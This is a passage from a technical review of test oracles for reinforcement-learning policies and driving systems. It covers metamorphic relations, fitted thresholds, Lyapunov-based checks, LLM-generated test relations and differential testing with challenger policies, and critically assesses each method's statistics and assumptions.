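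The same group has since added oracles that don't need relaxations. The oracles in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compare a policy with other versions saved during its training, and can switch between versions to build a better plan. They were competitive on their own and worked best combined with other oracles, but the experiments again used ASNets in classical planning.

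### From crashes to low rewards, and back into training

*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends π-fuzz to policies that succeed but earn less reward than they could. If state t relaxes state s, making the task easier, the policy's expected reward from t should be at least as high as from s. The oracle runs the policy N times from each state, pairs the runs, and flags t only if the run from t earned less in every pair.

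This rule is less likely to raise a false alarm by chance than the one in the original bug oracle. If the two states have the same distribution of rewards, each pair favours s at most half the time, so with N = 10 the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 1,024. But the oracle also misses many real faults. If the policy does worse from t in 90% of pairs, the oracle flags t with a probability of only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

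A change that makes failure easier to avoid may also lower the best possible reward. Suppose landing earns 100 points, the discount factor is 0.99, and lowering the surface delays the landing by 20 steps. The 100 points are then worth 82% as much as before, so even a perfect policy could earn less from the "easier" state. A relation about rewards therefore needs a separate justification from a relation about failure.

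The study also used the bugs to improve the policy. Before training, the fuzzer generated a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states. The oracle tested the current policy on this pool after every 2% of the training and added any bug states to a collection. Training episodes then started from the collection with probability

q = α(1 − Δ)

and from an ordinary initial state otherwise. Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all rewards by the largest. For example, rewards of 100, 80 and 100 give Δ = 0.2, so with α = 0.5 the policy starts 40% of its episodes from bug states. When the rewards fluctuate more, q falls and the policy spends more time on the ordinary task. States that the oracle flags repeatedly appear in the collection several times, so training starts from them more often.

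Eniser and colleagues compared this method with standard training in six games, with five training runs for each method, and counted the bugs in policies with similar rewards.

| Result | Games |
| --- | --- |
| Clearly fewer bugs | LunarLander, Highway |
| Slightly fewer bugs | Go To Object, Dynamic Obstacle |
| Mixed | Intersection, BipedalWalker |

The guided runs produced somewhat fewer high-reward policies but still reached the top reward range in every game. In BipedalWalker, Eniser and colleagues suspect that training was unstable and that the policy forgot the ordinary task while it trained on bug states. The Highway game here uses a different simulator than the 2022 version, so the argument that removing a car can't hurt would need rechecking for its traffic.

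As described, the procedure takes its starting states for training from the same fixed pool that it uses to count the remaining bugs, so some of the improvement may be specific to those states. A fairer test would count bugs in a fresh pool, preferably one generated by a different method, because in the retraining experiment by Kang and colleagues, training on one fuzzer's crashes sometimes increased the number of crashes another fuzzer found.

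## General relations with fitted thresholds

Relaxations require either a person who knows what makes a task easier or a formal model that contains this knowledge. In *MDPMORPH*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid needing either by deriving nine metamorphic relations from the general structure of Markov decision processes. Their tool, MDPMorph, applies the same nine relations to every task and changes only the thresholds, which it fits to the behaviour of an existing agent.

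### Nine relations for any task

The test input is the starting state. Single-step relations compare one action, multi-step relations compare part of an episode, and whole-episode relations compare two complete runs.

| Group | Change to the start | What should hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-step (three relations) | Add noise, shift or rescale | The first action is nearly the same |
| Multi-step (one relation) | None | A longer run earns more reward than a shorter one |
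| Multi-step (three relations) | Add noise, shift or rescale | The episode ends in nearly the same way |
| Whole-episode (one relation) | None | The states are nearly the same throughout |
| Whole-episode (one relation) | None | The rewards are nearly the same throughout |

Let s₀ and s₀′ be the starting states of the source and follow-up tests, δ a small random change, and each τ a threshold. The single-step relation for noise is

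s₀′ = s₀ + δ ⇒ ‖a₀ − a₀′‖ < τ₁

where a₀ and a₀′ are the first actions. If a car starts a few centimetres further left, its first steering command should hardly change. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the two actions must be identical, and Li and colleagues keep the change to the start within 0.02.

The multi-step relation for noise compares the last states of the two episodes:

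s₀′ = s₀ + δ ⇒ D((s_{f−k}, …, s_f), (s′_{f−k}, …, s′_f)) < τ₃ for some k ≥ 0

Here f is the final step and D is a distance between two sequences. A second paper on the tool, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), describes this distance as the sum of the distances at each step. Including more steps never makes that sum smaller, so "for some k" amounts to comparing only the two final states.

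The whole-episode relation for states is

s₀′ = s₀ ⇒ D(S, S′) < τ₄

where S and S′ are the full sequences of states. Both runs start from the same state, so only random events can make them differ. Without randomness, no policy can violate the relation. CartPole and BipedalWalker have no noise of their own, so Li and colleagues added some. The relation therefore measures how well a policy copes with small disturbances. In an example from the tool paper, a CartPole mutant balanced the pole in the first run, but in the second it kept pushing the cart the wrong way until the pole fell.

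The relation about longer runs depends on the reward, which someone has to design. The highway game gives no points until the agent crashes or reaches the end, so an agent still driving after 20 steps has earned the same as it had after 10. Li and colleagues consider this relation similar to the one in π-fuzz and give that as their reason for not comparing the two tools. The resemblance is slight, because π-fuzz compares an easier task with a harder one, whereas this relation compares two stretches of the same task.

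### A foot that clears the edge by a millimetre

Li and colleagues justify the relations under three assumptions:

- The environment is Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in state or action has a limited effect on the next state and the reward.
- The agent is deterministic and memoryless, so it always takes the same action in the same state.
- Noise in the state transitions is the only source of randomness.

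For the next state P(s, a), the first assumption means that a fixed number L exists such that, for all states and actions,

‖P(s, a) − P(s′, a′)‖ ≤ L(‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖)

A walking robot breaks this condition whenever its foot meets an edge. Suppose the foot swings towards a stump at 2 metres per second. If it is 1 mm above the top, it passes over and keeps its speed, but if it is 1 mm below, it hits the stump and stops. The two states differ by 0.002 before contact and by about 2 afterwards, so L would have to be at least 1,000. At 0.1 mm above and below the top, L would have to be at least 10,000, and no fixed L is large enough for every such pair.

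Li and colleagues argue that BipedalWalker meets the condition, but they consider only continuous physical quantities and omit "abrupt indicators". The robot's state includes contact sensors in its feet, and those contacts often decide whether it falls. Their formula for the reward also has no term for falling, although their description of the task mentions a penalty for it. They made small changes to the environments, such as filtering signals, so that the assumptions would hold during the experiments. The robot they tested may therefore be smoother than the standard one.

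Even a valid L may be of little use over a whole episode. If the policy and environment together can increase a difference by 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 at the start can grow to about 138 after 100 steps, so the bound is too loose to give any reason to expect similar endings.

The assumptions also don't require the policy to be smooth. In CartPole, the agent can only push left or right, and it can't balance the pole by always pushing the same way, so a good policy must switch somewhere. Two states on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close, and a correct policy violates the requirement of identical actions there. Tests can miss this because they compare only the first actions of an episode, and the policy may push the same way from every start. The tool can also compare the policy's action probabilities, which would avoid the sudden jump but require another threshold.

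### Fitting the thresholds

For each task, Li and colleagues generated 50 sets of 100 random starts and 160 mutants. They used 80% of the test pairs and half of the mutants to fit the thresholds, and kept the rest for evaluation. The starts came from the range used in training, so the tests don't cover situations outside it.

Each threshold starts at zero. The fitting program runs the original agent on 4,000 test pairs, raising the threshold after a violation and lowering it slightly otherwise. It also runs the mutants to check how many the threshold still catches. The aim is to catch as many mutants as possible without any false alarms on the original agent.

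Because the program allows no false alarms, a single unusual pair can determine the threshold. Suppose the final states are within 0.3 of each other in 3,999 pairs, but in the last pair the robot falls in only one run and the distance is 2.5. The threshold must then be at least 2.5, so a later version of the agent could be eight times less consistent in ordinary runs without violating the relation.

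The original agent violated none of the relations on the 1,000 pairs kept for evaluation. If the pairs are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that its true violation rate is below about 0.3% per relation. MDPMorph counts an agent as faulty after a single violation, so at a rate of 0.3%, a set of 100 pairs would still raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

Fitting is also slow for the larger tasks. Running all nine relations on a set of 100 tests took about three minutes on average in CartPole, but ten hours in BipedalWalker. At that rate, the 40 fitting sets for BipedalWalker would take about 400 hours if run one after another.

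### Which mutants the relations caught

The table gives the average share of the 80 evaluation mutants that each relation detected.

| Relation | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar first action (three relations) | 0.74–0.77 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.79–0.94 |
| More reward from a longer run | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Similar ending (three relations) | 0.54–0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.91 |
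| Similar states throughout | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Similar rewards throughout | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average of all nine | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Every mutant violated at least one relation, and 149 of the 240 (62%) violated all nine. Most mutants that individual relations missed had changes to single neurons or whole layers. Seven neuron-level mutants violated only one relation, and 13 layer-level mutants violated only two or three. Every mutant with random noise in its weights violated at least five. Li and colleagues explain that an ordinary starting state may not activate the damaged neuron or layer, so the first action hardly changes. They suggest choosing starting states that activate more of the network.

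Most of the mutants were badly broken, which makes these detection rates less impressive. The original agents completed 95% of CartPole tests, 96% of LunarLander tests and 90% of BipedalWalker tests. The median mutant completed 0%, 53% and 0%. Only nine of the 240 mutants completed at least as many tests as the original, so a tester who compared completion rates would have found the other 231 worse. Some of those differences may be due to chance, and this comparison needs a handwritten definition of success. But the best general relation also relies on a handwritten reward. In CartPole, the agent earns one point per step, so comparing rewards means comparing how long the pole stays up.

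A severely damaged mutant can still go undetected. A CartPole mutant that always drops the pole in the same way after the same number of steps can satisfy every relation that requires similar endings, states or rewards. This may be why the relations about endings did worst in CartPole, where at least half of the mutants never succeeded. LunarLander mutants often succeeded from some starts and failed from others, which makes their endings easy to tell apart.

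Li and colleagues mutated the trained networks directly and left out faults in training, partly because each retraining took about 1.5 hours. They used the same eight operators to create the mutants for fitting and for evaluation. The results therefore don't show how well the relations would detect mutants built from real faults, such as those in μPRL.

### Why the current agent counts as correct

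The fitting program treats every violation by the original agent as a false alarm, even though the original BipedalWalker agent fails 10% of its tests. If a relation exposes one of those failures, the program raises the threshold until the relation no longer exposes it. The threshold used to judge later agents therefore allows for a fault in the current one.

For this reason, Li and colleagues restrict fitted thresholds to regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. The thresholds can't show whether the old version was good.

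Even for regression testing, the experiment leaves out healthy retrained agents. The next version of an agent will usually be retrained, and two healthy training runs can produce different behaviour. Li and colleagues measured false alarms only on the agent they had used for fitting, so we don't know how often MDPMorph would flag a healthy new version. The closest evidence is that MDPMorph flagged all nine mutants that completed at least as many tests as the original. Li and colleagues argue that such an agent may still have a fault, for example if a small change makes a car swerve before it recovers. That is possible, but MDPMorph would also raise these alarms if the new agent behaved differently without being faulty.

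A tester can avoid depending on the old agent by setting the thresholds by hand, which the tool allows, but this brings back the problem of hand-set tolerances. Li and colleagues say they fitted the thresholds because they lacked the domain knowledge to choose them, even though CartPole, LunarLander and BipedalWalker are standard benchmarks. A tester would probably find it harder to choose thresholds for a new robot.

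### Rewards for a random policy

Two other general oracles need no trusted agent. They test the training program instead of a finished policy. Each gives the program a task with a known answer and checks whether the program learns that answer.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, make up the answer at random. Their oracle selects a few states, assigns each a random action and rewards the agent for following this "intended policy". Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agent complies:

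compliance = similarity of the states × similarity of the actions

The oracle compares the current state with the nearest selected state, and the agent's action with the intended one. It then fits a straight line to the average compliance over training. If the line slopes upwards, the agent is learning. The oracle repeats this for ten random policies and classifies the program as faulty if too few of them show an upward trend.

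*Design and Evaluation of Test Oracles for Control-CPS and Reinforcement Learning Software* (Zhang, 2026) gives the settings for a later version. In MountainCar, a force within 0.3 of the intended one scores 1, a force within 0.5 scores 0.7, and any other force scores 0. If the state similarity is 1 and the force is off by 0.4, compliance is 0.7 and the reward is 3.5. In Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, the settings allow only the selected squares. Compliance is therefore always 0 or 1, and the fuzzy logic has no effect.

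The upward trend is a weak requirement. If a program learns nothing, the line should still slope upwards about half the time by chance. The later version passes a program when at least six of the ten trends are upward, which would happen by chance in 38% of cases, compared with 17% under the original requirement of seven.

The tests covered 56 combinations of a faulty program and an environment. Zhang and colleagues detected the fault in 19 with the original oracle, while a panel of five people detected it in 31 by watching the agents and looking at training curves. The version of the oracle in Zhang's thesis detected only 13. It had a lower threshold and no longer checked for a sudden loss of compliance late in training, and both changes let more programs pass. The original paper's claim of an advantage in complex environments is based on MountainCar, where the oracle detected 10 of 20 faulty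 cases and the panel detected 8. The oracle raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only five correct cases.

Testers also have to adapt the oracle to each environment by choosing a distance between states, two similarity functions, a cut-off distance, a default reward and a formula that turns compliance into reward. Zhang gives this dependence on the environment as one reason for developing a different oracle.

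### An energy that should always fall

The second oracle supplies its own environments. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, generate simple control problems for which they already know a good controller:

X(t + 1) = A·X(t) + B·U(t), with U(t) = −K·X(t)

X is the state, U is the action, and A, B and K are matrices. The controller K brings the system to rest at zero. For such a system, control theory provides a Lyapunov function V(X) = XᵀPX, which works like an energy that falls at every step. The matrix P comes from solving

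(A − BK)ᵀ P (A − BK) − P + Q = 0

where Q can be the identity matrix.

In a single-variable example with A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = 0.7, the known controller halves the state at each step. With Q = 1, the equation becomes 0.25P − P + 1 = 0, which gives P = 4/3. At X = 2, the energy is 5.33. If a trained agent chooses U = −1, the next state is 1.4 and the energy falls to 2.61. If it chooses U = 0, the next state is 2.4 and the energy rises to 7.68, which counts against the agent.

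The oracle trains an agent on each of 20 such systems, with a reward that is higher when the energy is low and the state is near zero. It then runs each agent for one step from each of 800 random states. An agent passes if the energy falls in a large enough share of those states, and the training program passes if enough of its agents do. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 56 faulty and 56 correct programs, based on three training algorithms from the library Stable Baselines3. Three people also judged the programs from recorded episodes of two ordinary tasks.

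| States where energy must fall | Agents that must pass | Faulty programs found | Correct programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 75% | 45 | 15 |
| 97.5% | 75% | 36 | 2 |
| 95% | 75% | 34 | 0 |
| 90% | 25% | 20 | 0 |
| Human judges | – | 38 | 38 |

The human judges did no better than guessing, so they are an easy baseline to beat. This was partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a program as faulty if any of its six recordings looked abnormal. If the judges had wrongly marked 17% of recordings from correct programs as abnormal, with each error independent of the others, the rule would have flagged about two-thirds of those programs.

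All 15 false alarms at the strictest setting involved the algorithm TD3, for which the oracle flagged every program, correct or faulty. The correct programs are copies of only three distinct programs, with added instructions that do nothing, so the 15 false alarms are the same error repeated on one program. Loosening the first threshold to 95% removed these false alarms but made the oracle miss 11 more faults. Zhang and colleagues call the best choice of thresholds an open problem, and they compare the settings on the same programs they use to report results. Someone testing a fourth algorithm wouldn't know in advance which setting to trust, and would also have to choose a learning rate and a training length that give a correct program a fair chance to learn.

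This oracle needs no knowledge of the final task, so it can't find faults specific to that task. Zhang explains that both oracles check whether the software can learn a hidden policy, not how it performs in a particular application. If the designers of the highway game set the crash penalty so low that reckless driving earned the most points, a correct training program would pass the Lyapunov test and still learn to drive recklessly.

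## Relations and tests proposed by language models or evolutionary search

A general oracle lacks task-specific knowledge, such as the rule that cars must stop at red lights. Much of this knowledge is already written down in traffic rules, product specifications and simulator code, which large language models can read. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies and presents language models as a way to reduce the manual work that has long held back metamorphic testing.

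In the usual pipeline, a language model reads a document or program and proposes a relation or a parameter to change. A language model or an ordinary program then turns the proposal into executable tests. Finally, another language model or a person filters out invalid relations and tests.

### From a traffic rule to a relation

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, apply this pipeline to networks that predict a car's speed and steering from video. One of their traffic rules says that drivers must stop at a steady red light before entering the crosswalk or intersection. A language model rewrites it in three parts:

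- **Given** that the car is approaching an intersection
- **when** AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside
- **then** the car should slow down.

The first two parts form the input relation, and the third is the output relation.

The language model has to choose each part from a fixed list of road types, changes and behaviours. Another language model drafted this list, and the researchers refined it with two experts on driving systems. The only behaviours on it are slowing down, turning left, turning right and keeping the current speed and steering, so the rule about stopping becomes a relation about slowing down. A car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h and then runs the red light satisfies this relation. In one test, a network slowed the car without stopping it, and AutoMT reported no violation, although human drivers said the car should have stopped. Liang and colleagues explain that such networks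 rarely output a speed of zero, but this relation couldn't have exposed that fault in any network.

In AutoMT, three language models write candidate relations for each traffic rule. GPT-4o then answers yes or no on whether each candidate is complete, agrees with the rule and is consistent, and AutoMT keeps the best one. This filter compares the relation with the rule, but a relation can resemble its rule and still be wrong in actual driving. For example, AutoMT turned a rule against exceeding the posted speed limit into a relation requiring a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears. One expert strongly disagreed with this relation because a car already driving below the limit has no reason to slow down.

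Three experts in metamorphic testing agreed that each relation matched its rule in 93.3% of ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. Some relations hold only in certain situations, so AutoMT also matches relations to scenes. A model describes each recorded scene, and GPT-4o uses this description and the car's speed and steering to choose a relation that fits. GPT-4o should therefore choose the speed-limit relation only if the car is driving too fast.

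### Making the follow-up scene

The source tests were 384 recorded clips of ten frames each. AutoMT uses an image-editing model to add a red light or change the weather, then a video model to generate a new clip from the edited image. A follow-up test is valid if the road type hasn't changed, the parts of the relation are consistent and the intended change is visible. Language and vision models check all three conditions.

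The table compares AutoMT with nine handwritten relations from earlier studies and with two simpler uses of GPT-4o. The violation rate is the average over six driving networks and both regions.

| Source of relations | Valid tests, Germany | Valid tests, California | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% | 17.4% |
| Handwritten relations | 50.4% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
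| GPT-4o with traffic rules, no fixed list | 31.5% | 19.6% | 7.6% |

GPT-4o produced fewer valid tests when given the traffic rules without the expert-refined list than when given no rules at all. Liang and colleagues found that without the list, its relations were too detailed for the image editor to carry out. The list therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

Most invalid tests failed because the intended change wasn't visible. The change was visible in only 46% of AutoMT's German tests and 50% of its Californian tests. If every edit had worked and the other two checks were independent, about 89% and 96% would have been valid. The low validity rates mainly reflect the limits of image editing, since a simulator can place a red light exactly where the tester wants it.

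### Whether the violations are faults

AutoMT had a higher violation rate than the handwritten relations for every network in both regions, by between 1 and 14 percentage points. (The "up to 20.55%" in the paper's abstract is the largest gap to a GPT-4o baseline.) The machine-written relations may not explain the whole difference. AutoMT matched its relations to the scenes, whereas the handwritten ones were chosen at random. A randomly chosen relation may change little, for example by adding a car to a road that already has several. AutoMT also made 46 kinds of change, including a crash on the road and a dust storm, compared with nine for the handwritten relations. Using AutoMT's matching with the handwritten relations would separate these effects.

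The tolerance also affects the violation rate. For a "slow down" relation, the predicted speed must fall below a bound that depends on how much the predictions of all six networks vary. Replacing one network with a more erratic one could therefore change whether the other five pass.

To find out whether the violations were real, Liang and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers whether the networks' predictions were reasonable in 118 valid tests.

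| | Drivers objected | Drivers did not object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoMT reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| AutoMT reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers didn't object to about a third of the violations, and AutoMT missed 39% of the cases they did object to. AutoMT and the drivers agreed in 66% of cases, but unrelated judgements with the same totals would have agreed in 50%. The drivers also often disagreed with each other, so their judgements aren't a reliable standard of correctness.

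In one disputed case, AutoMT added snow and the network kept its speed. The drivers considered the speed safe, but Liang and colleagues maintain that a car should slow down in snow. This relation has the same problem as "more rain, lower speed".

As with DeepTest, the networks never controlled a car. Liang and colleagues leave tests in a simulator to future work.

### GPT-4 reads the simulator's code

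In Gimitest, Gross and colleagues use GPT-4 to choose what to vary in a simulator. Gimitest retrieves CartPole's source code, and GPT-4 identifies parameters such as gravity, the cart's mass and the pole's length. GPT-4 then writes tests that change these values, and Gimitest runs them and records the results. This automates the choice of variables and values, which is part of designing a mutation operator.

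Gross and colleagues conclude only that this kind of automation is possible for CartPole. They don't report how many of the generated tests were valid, how many faults the tests found or how the tests compared with ones written by a person. CartPole is also an easy case, because its code is short and public, and GPT-4 had probably seen it during training.

Generated code can run without errors and test nothing. In Gymnasium's CartPole, the program adds the masses of the cart and the pole when it creates the environment, and the equations of motion use this stored total. If a test later doubles only the variable for the cart's mass, the cart moves exactly as before. A tester who didn't know this might conclude that the policy copes well with a heavier cart.

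Changing a parameter doesn't determine what the policy should do. In CartPole, the cart can push with only limited force, so if gravity is strong enough, no policy can save a tilted pole. Someone still has to decide which failures were avoidable. For their metamorphic test of CartPole, Gross and colleagues defined a relaxation by hand instead of using GPT-4, with a smaller initial pole angle making the task easier. They found more than 100 cases where the policy succeeded from the harder start and failed from the easier one.

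### A comparison with an expert's tests

Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, compared generated tests directly with an expert's. They tested a simulation of a ship engine's lubricating oil being cooled, in which a conventional controller, rather than a learned policy, adjusts a valve to keep the oil at a set temperature. The simulation comes as a sealed software unit, so testers have its specification but can't see its equations.

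GPT-4.1 reads the specification and proposes scenarios with expected results. In one scenario, the engine load jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 after 150 seconds, and the oil must settle within one degree of its 70-degree target by 700 seconds. These checks aren't metamorphic relations because each applies to a single run, but writing either kind of test requires GPT-4.1 to predict how the system will respond.

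Without human review, six runs of the pipeline produced 54 scenarios, of which 25 (46%) were valid. When an expert reviewed the proposals, nearly all were valid. Mughees and colleagues then created 70 mutants by altering the simulation's recorded outputs, for example by replacing part of a temperature curve with random values. The expert's own scenarios detected 48 mutants (a score of 0.685), and six generated scenarios detected 47 (0.67).

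Mughees and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the expert's review of the scenarios GPT-4.1 generated, and an expert also helped write the prompts. The study therefore compares an expert working alone with GPT-4.1 working with an expert, and doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can replace the expert.

The mutants also test only part of what makes a scenario good. Mughees and colleagues altered the outputs after each run, so a scenario didn't need to trigger a fault inside the system. In the earlier notation, the scores mostly concern D, the faulty behaviour that the checks would flag, and give little information about R, the inputs that the tests can reach. The study also doesn't report how many mutants both sets of scenarios detected. Together they could have detected anywhere from 48 to all 70, so it is unclear whether the generated scenarios would add anything to the expert's.

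### Evolving scenes and changes together

Evolutionary search can look for good combinations of a source test and a change to it. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, use this method to compare two versions of a driving system. Their tool, CoCoMagic, evolves one population of driving scenes and another of changes, such as adding a pedestrian or rain. It recombines and mutates the most successful members of each population. A scene's score is its best result across the changes paired with it, and changes are scored the same way.

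For a scene s and a change q, let E_old and E_new be the extent to which the old and new versions violate a relation. The result of the pair is

Diff(s, q) = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

The result is 1.6 whether the update increases the violation of the relation from 0.4 to 2.0 or reduces it from 2.0 to 0.4. If both versions violate the relation by 2.0, the result is zero, so the search ignores even a serious fault that both versions share.

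CoCoMagic uses 11 metamorphic relations that Yousefizadeh and colleagues took from earlier studies, and it doesn't evolve them. Five require the car to slow down, for example at night or when a pedestrian appears, and six require its steering to stay the same. People also set the ranges of the variables and decided how to measure a violation.

Another constraint keeps the tests realistic. Yousefizadeh and colleagues recorded about 800 scenes while the system drove in CARLA. If neither the source scene nor the changed scene is close enough to a recorded one, CoCoMagic divides the score by

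e^(6.66(d − θ))

where d is the distance to the nearest recorded scene and θ is the permitted distance. Exceeding the limit by 0.1 almost halves the score. This steers the search away from implausible traffic, but also from plausible situations that the system hasn't met yet.

The experiment compared the original InterFuser driving system with a retrained version. Each search method ran ten times, with 500 simulations per run. For the relations about speed, CoCoMagic's tests averaged 1.55, compared with 1.11 for random search and 1.01 for a standard genetic algorithm. CoCoMagic also found more distinct tests under most settings, but the genetic algorithm found more when tests had to be very different from each other to count as distinct.

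Handwritten relations can be false too. One of the 11 requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way after the tester changes its position, for example by moving it to another lane. If the new lane is clear, the car may not need to steer at all. Comparing two versions removes some of these false alarms, because two correct versions will often violate a false relation equally. But if only the updated version steers correctly, the false relation gives this improvement a high score.

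Evolutionary search can also help find metamorphic relations. Yousefizadeh and colleagues cite DroneMR, which combines this search with inferring relations from context and has been used to test a small drone in simulation.

### Is reviewing cheaper than inventing?

A language model can write a relation that sounds right but is false. Any test that uses it may then raise a false alarm. An expert who could recognise the mistake could perhaps have written a correct relation without the model.

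For the oil cooler, GPT-4.1 predicted that the oil would return to its target temperature after the engine load rises. In *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, Kulshreshtha, Mughees and colleagues (2026) used several language-model agents to write metamorphic relations for the same system. Under one of these relations, the oil temperature should "eventually" be higher than in the original run if the load is higher. Both expectations can be true if "eventually" means at some point, because the oil may warm up briefly before the controller corrects it, but they contradict each other if it means in the end. A reviewer has to know how the controller works to notice the difference.

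The usual reply is that reviewing a relation takes less time than inventing one. Terragni's point that a relation is a one-time effort strengthens this argument, because a single review can cover millions of tests. If a review takes ten minutes and 46% of proposals are valid, as in the unreviewed scenarios for the oil cooler, each valid relation takes about 22 minutes of an expert's time. That is worthwhile if inventing one takes longer. Mughees and colleagues report that generating a batch of scenarios took less than a minute, but not how long the expert's review took.

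The reviewer will also miss some mistakes. If the reviewer accepts every valid proposal but catches only 90% of the false ones, about one in ten accepted relations will be false. Subtle mistakes, like the one in "more rain, lower speed", are especially likely to get through.

A language model can do some of the reviewing. Kulshreshtha and colleagues have one model propose relations and a stronger one correct them. But they note that earlier studies of machine-written relations stress the need for expert validation, and they call reducing this dependence an open challenge.

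Zheng and colleagues describe language models that derive relations from requirements, documentation and source code, and the number of studies on this approach has grown rapidly since 2024. But the experiments with AutoMT, Gimitest and the oil cooler don't show how often a machine-written relation is true for a learned policy acting in an environment. The networks tested with AutoMT only made predictions from video, Gross and colleagues didn't use GPT-4 to write relations in the Gimitest experiments, and the oil cooler has a conventional controller.

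The highway game is small enough for an exact oracle, so it would be a good place to test whether reviewing proposed relations takes experts less time than writing new ones. A language model could read the game's code and propose relations about when a crash is avoidable, and the oracle could check any violations found. Researchers could then time one expert reviewing these relations and another writing new ones.

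## Using another policy or a planner as the reference

A tester who has another policy or a planner can use it to show, without a metamorphic relation, that the agent's crash on the highway was avoidable. A better policy could have avoided the crash if the other policy or planner reaches the end from the same start with the same random events. Software engineers call this differential testing, which means running the same input through two or more independent programs and comparing the results.

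The reference can be another trained policy or a planner, which is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal. If the reference succeeds where the policy under test fails, the task is possible. If the reference fails too, the result is inconclusive, because the task may be impossible or the reference may have the same weakness as the policy under test.

### A second policy as a validity check

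When comparing fuzzers, Kang and colleagues counted only the crashes that a validation policy avoided. They chose validation policies that were trained separately and had low failure rates under random testing.

| Task | Tested policy | Failure rate | Validation policy | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | DQN | 1.1% | PPO | 0% |
| BipedalWalker | TQC | 1.6% | SAC | 0% |
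| CARLA | Roach | 7.2% | CaRL | 2.5% |

The check saves the tester from writing validity rules for CARLA's 66 numbers, but it discards every failure that the two policies have in common. It would discard 2.5% of Roach's crashes if Roach and CaRL failed independently on random inputs, and 35% if CaRL failed only where Roach also failed. Some of the discarded crashes would come from impossible tasks, but others would come from real faults. Kang and colleagues don't report how many crashes they discarded.

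Policies with similar training, such as SAC and its extension TQC, are likely to share weaknesses. If neither of two highway agents encountered a stationary car in training, both might hit one, and the check would discard the crash even though braking would have prevented it. A low failure rate on random inputs is also weak evidence that a validation policy can handle inputs from a fuzzer, which searches for hard ones.

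Even a good reference can fail on solvable tasks. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the reference was a planner that reacts to other cars. In one set of avoidable scenarios from the CommonRoad driving benchmark, two learned planners failed 13% and 18% of the time, and the reference failed 8%. A tester who relied on this reference to identify avoidable scenarios would have wrongly discarded that 8%.

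Random events can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose random traffic makes a crash unavoidable from a given starting state half the time. If the traffic varies independently between the two policies' runs, there is a 25% chance that the tested policy crashes and the validation policy survives, and the check would count that crash as a fault. Fixing the random events with a key, as Betten and colleagues do, would prevent this, but testers can't fully control the traffic in CARLA.

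A more practical objection is that a developer with a better policy would use it. This doesn't matter when comparing fuzzers, but developers usually want to test the best policy they have. The reference then has to come from somewhere else, or be better only in certain situations.

### A challenger trained on the test logs

Training another strong policy from scratch can take weeks for a large system. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, instead train one on data that the tester already has. Their tool, DELTA, works in three steps:

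1. A fuzzer, in this case CureFuzz, looks for crashes for two hours and logs every state, action, reward and next state.
2. DELTA trains a second policy, the challenger, on these logs. It uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data without running new episodes.
3. DELTA fuzzes for another two hours, running both policies from each new start.

DELTA flags a start if

R(τ_challenger) > R(τ_tested) + δ

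where each τ is a trajectory, R is its total reward and δ is a margin that the tester chooses. He and colleagues set δ to zero in all their experiments. The condition can expose wasteful behaviour as well as crashes, but only if the reward reflects what the tester wants. If the highway reward put too much weight on speed, DELTA would flag a careful agent for losing to a reckless challenger.

Someone still has to design the mutations, too. DELTA adds small random changes to the starting state, and He and colleagues adapted these changes to each environment.

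They compared three training methods for the challenger. Behaviour cloning (BC) copies the logged actions. BCQ looks for better actions but stays close to those in the log, and CQL gives low value estimates to actions that are rare in the log. BCQ challengers led to the most flagged starts in all five environments, so He and colleagues used them for their main results. In this table, the first two numeric columns show average rewards, and the last two show the average number of flagged starts per run.

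| Environment | Tested policy | BCQ challenger | Flagged by DELTA | Flagged by the best other fuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 106 | 72 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 3,752 | 1,959 |
| Acrobot (swinging a jointed pendulum up) | −81.3 | −84.2 | 5,450 | 3,869 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 3,162 | 3,204 | 1,739 | 1,261 |
| Walker2D (a two-legged robot) | 3,926 | 4,004 | 1,543 | 1,150 |

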